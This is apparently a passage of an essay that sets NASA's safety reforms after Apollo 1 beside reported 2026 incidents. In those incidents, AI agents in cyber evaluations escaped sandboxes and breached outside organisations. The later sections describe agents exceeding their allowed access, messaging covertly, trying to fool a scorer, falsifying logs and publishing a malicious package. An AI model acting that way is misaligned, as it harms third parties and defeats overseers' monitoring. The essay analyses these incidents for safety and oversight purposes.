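On 13 January 1968 Gilruth's board found the mixture in an early version of the plan acceptable for the crew, assuming that leaking oxygen would gradually enrich it. Charles Berry, MSC's medical director and a member of the board, disagreed in a memorandum of 25 January, quoted by Apollo Explorer. He wrote that the crew would use up oxygen much faster than nitrogen leaked out.

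In Berry's example, the vent valve closes at 6 psi, leaving 3.6 psi of oxygen and 2.4 psi of nitrogen. The regulator adds no oxygen until the total pressure falls to 4.8 psi. Almost all the gas lost during that drop is oxygen, so the cabin then contains only about 49 per cent oxygen, or less than 2.4 psi. Breathing it is like breathing air at 12,000 feet. At the normal leak rate, the cabin takes another 50 hours or so to reach the equivalent of sea level.

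The procedure NASA adopted avoided this long wait. The astronauts breathed pure oxygen in their suits, starting before launch. In space, the spacecraft vented cabin gas at a controlled rate and replaced it with pure oxygen, which brought the cabin to about 95 per cent oxygen in four to six hours. Max Faget later said the cabin would reach about 80 per cent oxygen by the time the spacecraft arrived in orbit, which would require a good deal of oxygen to enter during the ascent. NASA's medical staff enthusiastically approved the final decision in April.

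Gilruth's board unanimously recommended the mixture on 4 March 1968, and NASA announced it on 14 March. Apollo Explorer records that on 2 April headquarters confirmed the order applied to tests on the pad and altitude-chamber tests with people inside. A change that covered only the launch would have left rehearsals like the plugs-out test as dangerous as before.

Low wanted to launch the lunar module full of pure oxygen, since it would have no crew and little electrical power. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the Saturn rockets, objected that oxygen leaking from the module could mix with hydrogen leaking from the rocket. Houston gave way and limited the module's atmosphere to 20 per cent oxygen. In this case, people responsible for another part of the vehicle noticed the danger before it caused an accident.

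### New rules for hazardous tests

NASA now defined every test in 100 per cent oxygen as hazardous. A rating given earlier to an uncrewed spacecraft could no longer exempt such a test from review, and the review no longer depended on someone at NAA recognising the danger. This was a clear improvement, but it added only one item to the list of hazards. Read literally, the definition did not cover the new 60/40 mixture, which still contained much more oxygen than air does.

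For hazardous tests, NASA added closed-circuit television inside the cabin and medical monitoring of all three astronauts. It equipped Launch Complex 34 with water hoses, extinguishers and a fan to clear smoke from the White Room. An escape wire let people slide from a height of more than 60 metres to the ground in seconds. KSC also obtained a mock-up for training rescue teams, and NASA required emergency training for staff who supported tests.

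NASA created flight safety offices, independent of the programme offices, at headquarters and its field centres. It also ordered safety officers to report directly to each centre's director. *Moonport* points out that KSC's safety officers already did, so this would not have prevented the mistake there. The more relevant reform required KSC's test conductors to send every procedure change to the Flight Safety Office for approval. KSC also took firm control of the spacecraft contractors in Florida, who had continued to look to their home offices for instructions.

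All these offices could still miss a danger that fell between their specialities. In January 1968 Phillips asked MSC to "take another look at the overall crew safety picture", from boarding to the end of the mission. In March a Crew Safety Review Board under John Hodge began looking for problems that the specialist committees might have missed between boarding and the end of the launch phase, a review that nobody had done for the plugs-out test.

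In its 1967 law authorising NASA's budget, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which NASA's *Background* describes as the agency's first independent body to provide continuous safety oversight. The law required the panel to review safety studies and operating plans referred to it, and to advise the administrator on hazards and safety standards. The current statute, published by FindLaw, allows up to nine members, no more than four of them NASA employees, and sets six-year terms.

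The panel only advises and has no authority to stop a test. It is more independent than the Apollo 204 Review Board, most of whose members came from NASA. But it could easily miss a routine rehearsal, because someone would first have to consider the plan important enough to refer to the panel.

### Delay and cost

Apollo 7, the first crewed Apollo flight, launched on 11 October 1968, almost 20 months after Grissom's flight had been due to launch. It carried Walter Schirra, Donn Eisele and Walter Cunningham. George Mueller of NASA attributed about 18 months of the delay to the accident. In May 1967 he had predicted a delay of only about a year, but redesigning the spacecraft took longer than expected.

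Mueller told Congress in March 1969 that the accident had added $410 million in direct costs, mainly for changes to the spacecraft. The Senate committee reported that NASA's estimate for the whole programme rose by $472 million between 1966 and May 1967, from $22.718 billion to $23.190 billion, or about 2 per cent. It attributed most of the increase to the longer launch schedule. The two figures measure overlapping costs in different ways, so they can't be added together.

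NAA accepted no incentive fee for Spacecraft 012 and agreed not to charge for accident-related changes such as the new hatch. This is hard to reconcile with Mueller's figure, unless NAA gave up its fee while NASA still paid the underlying costs.

### Apollo 13 and the nitrogen purge

Eleven Apollo crews flew without a comparable cabin fire. This is weak evidence by itself that the changes worked, because the 16 crewed Mercury and Gemini flights had also avoided one, with less protection. The burn tests are better evidence because engineers started fires and saw how far they spread.

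Another oxygen fire, in a tank outside the cabin, nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13 in April 1970. After a countdown test at KSC in March, the tank did not empty normally, so engineers boiled off the oxygen by running the tank's heaters for about eight hours. The safety switches meant to turn off the heaters were designed for the spacecraft's 28 volts, but the ground supply provided 65. The higher voltage welded the switches shut, and the heat badly damaged the Teflon insulation on the wires inside the tank. In flight, a short circuit ignited the insulation and the tank failed. NASA later tested how the tank's materials, wiring and fan motors could ignite in oxygen.

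The board that investigated Apollo 13 found that nobody had used this emptying procedure before and that the tank had never been tested for it. Officials from NASA and the contractors had discussed the procedure but did not recognise that it could overheat the tank, and many did not know how long the heaters had run. The new rule about tests in pure oxygen was little help, because the danger was hidden damage to equipment that would fly a few weeks later. As in Spacecraft 012, engineers had relied on Teflon under conditions much harsher than those in which it had seemed safe.

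The accident of 19 March 1981 was closer to a repeat of the earlier failure. It followed a countdown rehearsal for the first Space Shuttle flight, with no propellant in the external tank. During the rehearsal, nitrogen filled a compartment near Columbia's engines to keep explosive gases from building up. Engineers extended the nitrogen flow beyond its planned end to investigate a suspected leak.

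NASA's *Tough Transitions* (2011), a case study for safety training, explains how the change escaped review. The written instruction did not give the extra time needed, and somebody had marked "no" in the box for an increased hazard, so neither NASA's nor the contractor's safety staff had to examine the change. It was also one of more than 500 changes to the test procedure, which left little time to discuss each one.

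After the rehearsal, control room staff announced that the pad was clear. They knew nitrogen was still flowing but did not know that technicians were about to enter the compartment. Five men lost consciousness, some while trying to rescue others. The nearest air packs were too far away to use. John Bjornstad died that day and Forrest Cole on 1 April. Nicholas Mullon died in 1995 of complications from the accident, according to NASA's *Three Weeks Before Launch, the STS-1 Crew Completes a Countdown Demonstration*.

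The investigators compared the accident with Apollo 1 and found that in both cases NASA had failed to deal adequately with the hazards of the operation, communicated poorly and lacked proper means of rescue. They also concluded that KSC had still not complied with a 1967 congressional request to arrange for timely review of test procedures.

In 1967 nobody had classified the cabin's oxygen as a hazard, whereas in 1981 the original plan did treat the nitrogen flow as hazardous, but people missed that a change had extended the danger into a period when others would be working. The review still had much the same weakness, because safety staff saw a change only if someone else had already recognised that it made the work more dangerous. If *Moonport* is right that KSC's Flight Safety Office had to approve every change after the fire, NASA had abandoned or narrowed that rule by 1981.

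NASA then restricted late changes and required air checks, oxygen monitors, warning signs and standby emergency officers. Even so, in November 2010 a nitrogen purge caused a close call on the same pad, in a temporary enclosure without an oxygen monitor.

### Did the fire make the Moon landing possible?

People who worked on Apollo have often said that NASA would not have reached the Moon by 1969 without the fire, and there is some evidence for this. NASA's administrator, James Webb, told senators in November 1967 that the redesign used some knowledge available before the accident, but "which we could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". The fire forced NASA to accept that change. Low used the delay to impose much tighter control over modifications, and NASA removed a hazard that might have killed a later crew.

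The fire also delayed the landing less than it delayed the first crewed flight. The Saturn V did not fly until November 1967, and the lunar module's ascent engine still had problems in 1968. The landing would have had to wait for both even if Grissom had flown on schedule.

But some of the work credited to the fire had begun before it. NASA had already designed Block II, which corrected many of the first version's faults, and NAA was planning a new hatch. The schedule in force in January 1967 allowed for a landing before the end of 1968. A year later, the Senate committee judged that the accident had reduced the chance of landing before 1970.

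The redesign probably made the landing crews safer and may have improved NASA's chances of success. NASA could have done that work without a fatal accident, but its managers would have had to accept a long delay because of fire tests in which nobody had died.

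## What has gone wrong in AI tests thought to be contained?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing AI systems in supposedly closed environments when the systems broke into the computers of outside organisations. OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's systems breached three organisations that the company has not named. Neither company's account includes a formal risk rating from before the tests, but both companies had assumed the systems could not get out.

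### How developers contain a test

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can or will do. These incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers so that developers know what safeguards it needs before release. The model works as an agent, which can run commands, write programs and install software over many steps without a person directing each one. Developers keep it away from real targets by running it in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet and from their own networks.

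The sandbox matters more in these tests than in ordinary use. Models sold to customers come with classifiers, which detect and block dangerous activity. Developers switch these off for the test to measure the model's full ability, and they also instruct the model to attack something.

OpenAI's sandbox gave agents no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them download these from Artifactory, a store on its internal network that could fetch files from the internet. Many agents used the same store with the same login, so a flaw in the store could give all of them a way out of the sandbox. They could also leave messages for one another there.

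### Two months of signs at OpenAI

In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traced the trouble back to the spring, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried to break into the store after a task referred to files they could not reach | No response described |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving one another notes in the store | No response described |
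| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | At about this time, an internal team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store and scanned the internal network | Responders linked the scan to a cyber evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Used the store so heavily that it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the store and closed the flaws they knew of |
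| 7 July | | Restarted the cyber evaluations |

The May episodes happened during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model a high score on its training tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible as set because the agents could not reach the files they needed, but an agent that found a way round the obstacle could still earn a high score. OpenAI later found that agents increasingly probed the surrounding infrastructure during one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack. That model had also trained while the store's message board and its route to the internet were open. Training under these conditions probably made the model more likely to look for a way out of the test environment.

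The rebuilt store soon failed, and an agent reached the internet again at 00:06 GMT on 8 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another or why it mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That description is fair for the first odd notes in the store, but less so for the internet access, which was already forbidden when staff saw it in May.

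### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. In each, an agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the tasks have never been solved, and some are unintentionally impossible because the weakness cannot be exploited. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells, and on a research model it never meant to release. It let some agents work for much longer than its products allow, to find the limit of their ability.

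The agents rarely gave up. The harder the task and the longer they worked on it, the more likely they were to start looking for a way around it. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work.

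Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the program that scored the test to read their records and reject any flag they had obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat.

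OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were looking for solutions online. The outside researchers' explanation better fits the fact that the agents already had the flags. But the researchers had only six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long records to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The agents got in by using login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, along with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 workers in the service that processes Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also used an account at a second company for storage and took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform.

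Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and on 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

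OpenAI was still running ExploitGym on 19 July, when a security alert showed unusual activity in its own research systems, which agents in the test were by then attacking too. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. The two companies had been investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

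### Three breaches at Anthropic

The announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

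All six took place in or through test environments run by Irregular, an outside firm that builds cyber evaluations. The model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In its instructions, Anthropic stated that everything was a simulation and that there was no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two firms had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

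In the first incident, Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real website's address. In four runs, the model Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target and attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three incidents.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's employees to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register, so it first tried to buy a phone number to get one, failed to raise the money, and eventually found a free email provider that worked. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run it, including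 a security company's scanner that checks such packages for malware. The model used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems.

An internal research model caused the third incident. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

None of the victims had complained. Anthropic notified all three organisations on 27 July but had reached only two when it published its account. Neither of those two had noticed the intrusion. Without OpenAI's announcement, the breaches might have stayed unknown for much longer.

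Anthropic argues that this was closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had been told that nothing around them was real. The argument is convincing about how the models reached the internet, but less so about what some of them did there. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but it never stopped because of this. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Anthropic accepts that this fell short of how it wants the model to behave.

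Of the three models, only the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, and by then it had already broken in. It was also the newest, but Anthropic cautions that we can't tell from three uncontrolled incidents whether newer models behave better.

### Had anyone assessed the risk beforehand?

OpenAI's report calls ExploitGym routine testing in a secure environment. It lists the risks the network controls were meant to address, including unauthorised connections and poor visibility of what a model was doing online, and says the company based the controls on its understanding of the threat at the time. OpenAI had therefore considered that agents might reach the internet. But it assumed that the test was contained, and the report does not describe a formal rating of the test or any estimate of the harm to outsiders if the sandbox failed.

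Responders linked the network scan to the test on 27 June and advised that the run could continue, although they knew that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other machines. That advice is the closest thing to a risk assessment. OpenAI's account of the restart on 7 July lists technical repairs made beforehand but does not mention anyone reconsidering whether to run the test.

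Anthropic also assumed that the tests were contained, and neither it nor Irregular knew that the internet connection was open. Anthropic wrote afterwards that a test with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", though this was not a formal label like the one NASA gave the plugs-out test. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the runs as they happened would each have helped to reveal the problem.

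OpenAI also gave some employees access to a model designed to work on one problem for a long time. It did test this model beforehand, but according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use. It published this account on 20 July, the day it connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

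### What the companies stopped

OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym on 19 July and had blocked new runs by the next day. By 23 July it had stopped work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, except for one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July. OpenAI said in an August post that immediately after the incident it had also paused its most capable models in research runs that could execute code.

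OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The reasons were the attack and early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might reach the "critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework.

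Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says the breaches also led to a temporary halt in training. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

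On 20 September, two months after the attack, another OpenAI model, a research model in training, used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later disclosures. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing them.

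The September escape did much less damage than the July attack, but OpenAI reacted far more strongly than it had in June. A summer of work on the research environment had not been enough to prevent the escape.

By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The figure reflects a broad review of the agents' activity and doesn't mean that they broke into 100 organisations, but it does suggest that Hugging Face was not the only outside organisation affected.

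### Faster alarms

OpenAI's first new rules, in August, addressed the kind of decision its responders had faced on 27 June. An automated monitor now reviews models' actions and the reasoning they write out as they work, and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour, aiming to do so within 30 minutes. If the teams on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the run, whereas previously a test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

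The monitoring covers all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools. It uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack in detail, and agents in another incident might be less open.

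The July agents had tried to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records they examined, while OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use. The two findings may concern different copies of the records, but neither report makes this clear. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

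### Safety cases and reviews before a run

Alarms work only after a test has begun. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks and are already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration for now, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

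The guidelines respond closely to what went wrong in July. They recommend that developers check training tasks for faults, avoid rewarding models that cheat, and use frontier models to attack the sandbox and every service a model can reach from it. They also recommend keeping records that nobody can alter afterwards and using a monitor that can pause a run automatically. But they cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, not the use of finished models. On that wording, ExploitGym would not have needed a safety case, because it was an evaluation rather than a training run.

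OpenAI's next set of rules narrowed this gap. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and the company says it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain its most capable models. But because the reviews still come between stages, a single risky test within the research stage would not necessarily trigger one.

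OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and exceeded what users had authorised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

US government guidance comes closer to requiring an assessment before every test. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. One is to start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if the organisation's senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Others call for strict limits on network access and for checking that monitors and shutdown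 controls work before restarting an agent after an incident. If OpenAI had followed this guidance in July, its leaders would have had to approve the restart on the 7th. They might still have approved it, because the incident responders did not yet understand what the agents had been doing.

At the end of November or the beginning of December, OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed that every company should have to prove its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). At the first threshold, the company would mainly have to show that it can still monitor what its models are doing, which OpenAI says becomes harder as they become more capable.

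OpenAI favours setting the thresholds by a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

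## Does the comparison with AI evaluations hold?

The comparison holds best in how people misjudged the risk of a test. Both NASA and the AI companies saw danger more readily in the finished product than in the tests that came before it. The comparison holds less well for the investigations afterward, because NASA could burn a copy of its cabin to learn how the fire had spread, while AI developers have no equally good way to study what their models did.

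### The parallel, step by step

At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. People judge a test by looking for a familiar danger. At KSC this was propellant, explosives and similar materials. At AI companies it is the release of a model to the public.
2. The test does not involve that danger, so they treat it as routine.
3. The real danger is something that makes the test realistic. NASA sealed the crew in a cabin full of oxygen. OpenAI gave capable agents tools and told them to attack software.
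4. Because the test seems routine, they guard it less carefully than the real operation.
5. They apply an old judgement to a changed system without asking whether the change matters.

The whole chain is an inference from the two records, and some of its steps have better support than others. Even the Apollo half is often oversimplified. NASA's criteria covered much more than fuel, and the rating came from Spacecraft 009, but 24 Канал's *Почему экипаж "Аполлона-1" сгорел заживо*, a Russian-language news article, gives the unfuelled rocket as the reason for the rating.

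### Is release the AI industry's rocket fuel?

Some people in the AI industry treat release as the point where danger begins. *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products*, by decadeseven, quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as telling an interviewer, "If the product is not safe, just don't release it." That rule would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack.

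Marius Hobbhahn takes the opposite view. He runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models and is unrelated to the space programme. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He added that a smart misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, will already cause harm during training or internal tests.

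The 2026 incidents show that he is right about the possibility. Release still matters, though, because it puts a model in the hands of millions of people, some of whom will misuse it. Six months before the attack, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) made the more careful claim that harm can arise even if a company never deploys a model externally.

Companies also concentrate their protections on released models. OpenAI reports that the models in the July test lacked the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that its products have. Thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* quotes TIME reporter Harry Booth, who wrote that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was "not monitored by default". The problem may be common. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that AI researchers Alan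 Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune companies had often not deployed safeguards internally.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, but somebody can monitor a test without spoiling it. The lack of monitoring is therefore much more like the missing fire crew at Launch Complex 34 than the lack of classifiers is.

The comparison is weakest where it claims that people overlooked the danger. OpenAI knew its agents could attack things, which is why it put them in what it called "a highly isolated environment", as quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). A closer match in the Apollo record is the Senate committee's explanation that NASA's officials thought they had eliminated every source of ignition. Both organisations trusted one barrier and, partly for that reason, neglected the others, although neither inquiry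 made this comparison.

OpenAI also had a rating that might have applied. Its risk framework ranks models by what they can do, and "critical" is the highest level for cyber capability. After the attack, Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models had reached that level. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this.

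A developer runs a cyber evaluation to find out how dangerous a model is, so it has to choose precautions for the test before it has the result. NASA did not have this difficulty, because it could find out that nylon burns in oxygen without running a launch rehearsal.

### An approval that outlived its conditions

Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" and that people in the field had been running such tests for years. He said the difference was that the models had become more capable. This is the best evidence that a judgement about weaker models had carried over to stronger ones. But Saxe was describing a habit across an industry, whereas KSC had reviewed and classified a particular procedure for Spacecraft 009.

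Matt Suiche, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Tolmo, doubted that the latest models were necessary, telling Geo News that his company's agents had achieved similar results with older ones. If he is right, the old judgement may have been wrong for some time, and earlier tests may have ended safely partly by luck. NASA had been similarly reassured by the hours it had spent using oxygen in the altitude chamber without incident.

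Conditions can also change during a test. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said that OpenAI had relied on a fixed assessment made at the start. He thought that each new capability an agent acquires should prompt a new decision about its tools and whether to continue. Alabi spoke a month before OpenAI published its technical report, so he knew little about the company's internal decisions. But the report supports his general point, because the agents gained a message board, control of the package store and a route to the internet while OpenAI kept testing.

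Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. Under this rule, the rating for Spacecraft 009 would have lapsed as soon as KSC planned to put a crew aboard. However, this would have worked only if somebody had written down "no crew" as an assumption in 1966, and people tend to leave out assumptions they haven't noticed they are making.

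### Apollo as an example to follow

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 post headed "Moonshot Safety", presents NASA as a model for AI companies. Its author, writing before the attack on Hugging Face, argues that NASA advanced one tested step at a time, halted Apollo for twenty months after the fire, and reached the Moon because it had stopped. The author adds that the Soviet Union did not stop after its failures and never reached the Moon. The author wants AI companies to accept an independent body with the power to halt their progress, and to give outside testers at least sixty business days to test each frontier model.

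The post's claim that "No step was skipped" is wrong. In 1963, George Mueller decided to fly the Saturn V with all its stages live on the first attempt instead of testing them one by one. On the rocket's second flight, in April 1968, two engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. The next Saturn V carried the crew of Apollo 8 to the Moon. NASA had meant to test the lunar module in Earth orbit first, but the module was late, so Apollo 8 went without one. NASA also dropped a planned test flight in high Earth orbit.

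The author also says that NASA never left a contractor as the sole judge of its own work. But the contractor, NAA, decided whether the plugs-out test procedure needed a government safety review.

The twenty months are about right for crewed flights, but NASA flew three uncrewed Apollo missions during that time. The Soviet Union also launched no cosmonauts for eighteen months after Vladimir Komarov died in Soyuz 1 in April 1967, and it tested the spacecraft without crews during the pause. Soyuz 3 took off on 26 October 1968, fifteen days after Apollo 7. The author's claim about cutting corners is better supported, because Soviet engineers never test-fired the complete first stage of their N1 Moon rocket on the ground, and the rocket failed on all four of its flights.

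The United States and the Soviet Union each stopped flying crews for a similar time after a fatal accident, but only the United States landed people on the Moon, so the pause alone can't explain the difference. NASA's work during the pause, especially its burn tests and its control of materials, is a better example for AI companies than the length of the delay.

The author cites the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, as a warning, and so does *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI website by a former spacecraft test engineer. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and NASA's managers took each safe return as evidence that they could accept the damage. Both pieces predate July 2026, but OpenAI's two months of odd messages and forbidden internet access resemble Challenger more than Apollo 1, because Spacecraft 012 had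 not had a series of small cabin fires before the fatal one.

### Could NASA learn from its failure when AI developers can't?

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI, uses Apollo 1 to criticise AI companies. According to its page *Will there be warning shots?*, NASA's engineers were able to "figure out exactly what went wrong", whereas AI companies retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding its cause.

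A footnote on the page gives only a probable cause, a wire that a door had rubbed bare near a leaky coolant pipe. Even that is more definite than the Review Board's conclusion.

The argument is stronger without the claim that NASA found the exact cause. NASA understood fire well enough to make the cabin safer without knowing which wire had failed. OpenAI could repair its package store in much the same way. But OpenAI has no comparable method for removing whatever made its agents ready to break into another company, and it still disagrees with the outside researchers about what the agents were trying to achieve.

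AI developers are better able to investigate than the website suggests. They can read thousands of messages and pages of reasoning that the agents wrote during the attack, whereas NASA had to work from burnt metal, a few sensors and two short radio calls. OpenAI also found training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

The website predicts that people will mostly dismiss AI's warning signs. The companies' pauses in 2026 are evidence against this prediction, although OpenAI resumed training within weeks.

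### What the "normal technology" view predicts

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less worried about development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment. They say a system has to perform well in less critical work before an organisation trusts it with important decisions. A system that took its instructions too literally "would fail these earlier tests", and its developers would shut it down and redesign it.

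OpenAI's research model failed such a test and OpenAI shut it down, but only after it had harmed outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on failures during testing doing little harm. NASA had assumed the same about a rehearsal with an unfuelled rocket. They also expected that agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. The July attack is evidence against that.

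Their practical advice has held up better. They recommend giving a system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and adding circuit breakers that stop it at a set limit. OpenAI's shared store gave agents far more access than they needed, and the company's August rules added monitoring and a quicker way to stop a run.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also put most defences outside the model, with the people and systems it might harm. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Hugging Face detected its intruder before OpenAI did, but neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed a breach.

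They expect accidents and want institutions to learn from them. In Derek Thompson's paraphrase, new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. The measures they support include mandatory reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers. Arnold and Llerena, in *OpenAI models went rogue*, go further and call for an agency able to investigate AI incidents fully. Anthropic's breaches support the case for reporting rules, because they came to light only when the company searched its own records.

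### Oxygen does not pursue goals

When someone blocked their path, OpenAI's agents tried another route, and within about a day of the restart on 7 July one of them had found a new way to the internet. A fire does not do this, because it simply spreads wherever fuel, heat and oxygen allow.

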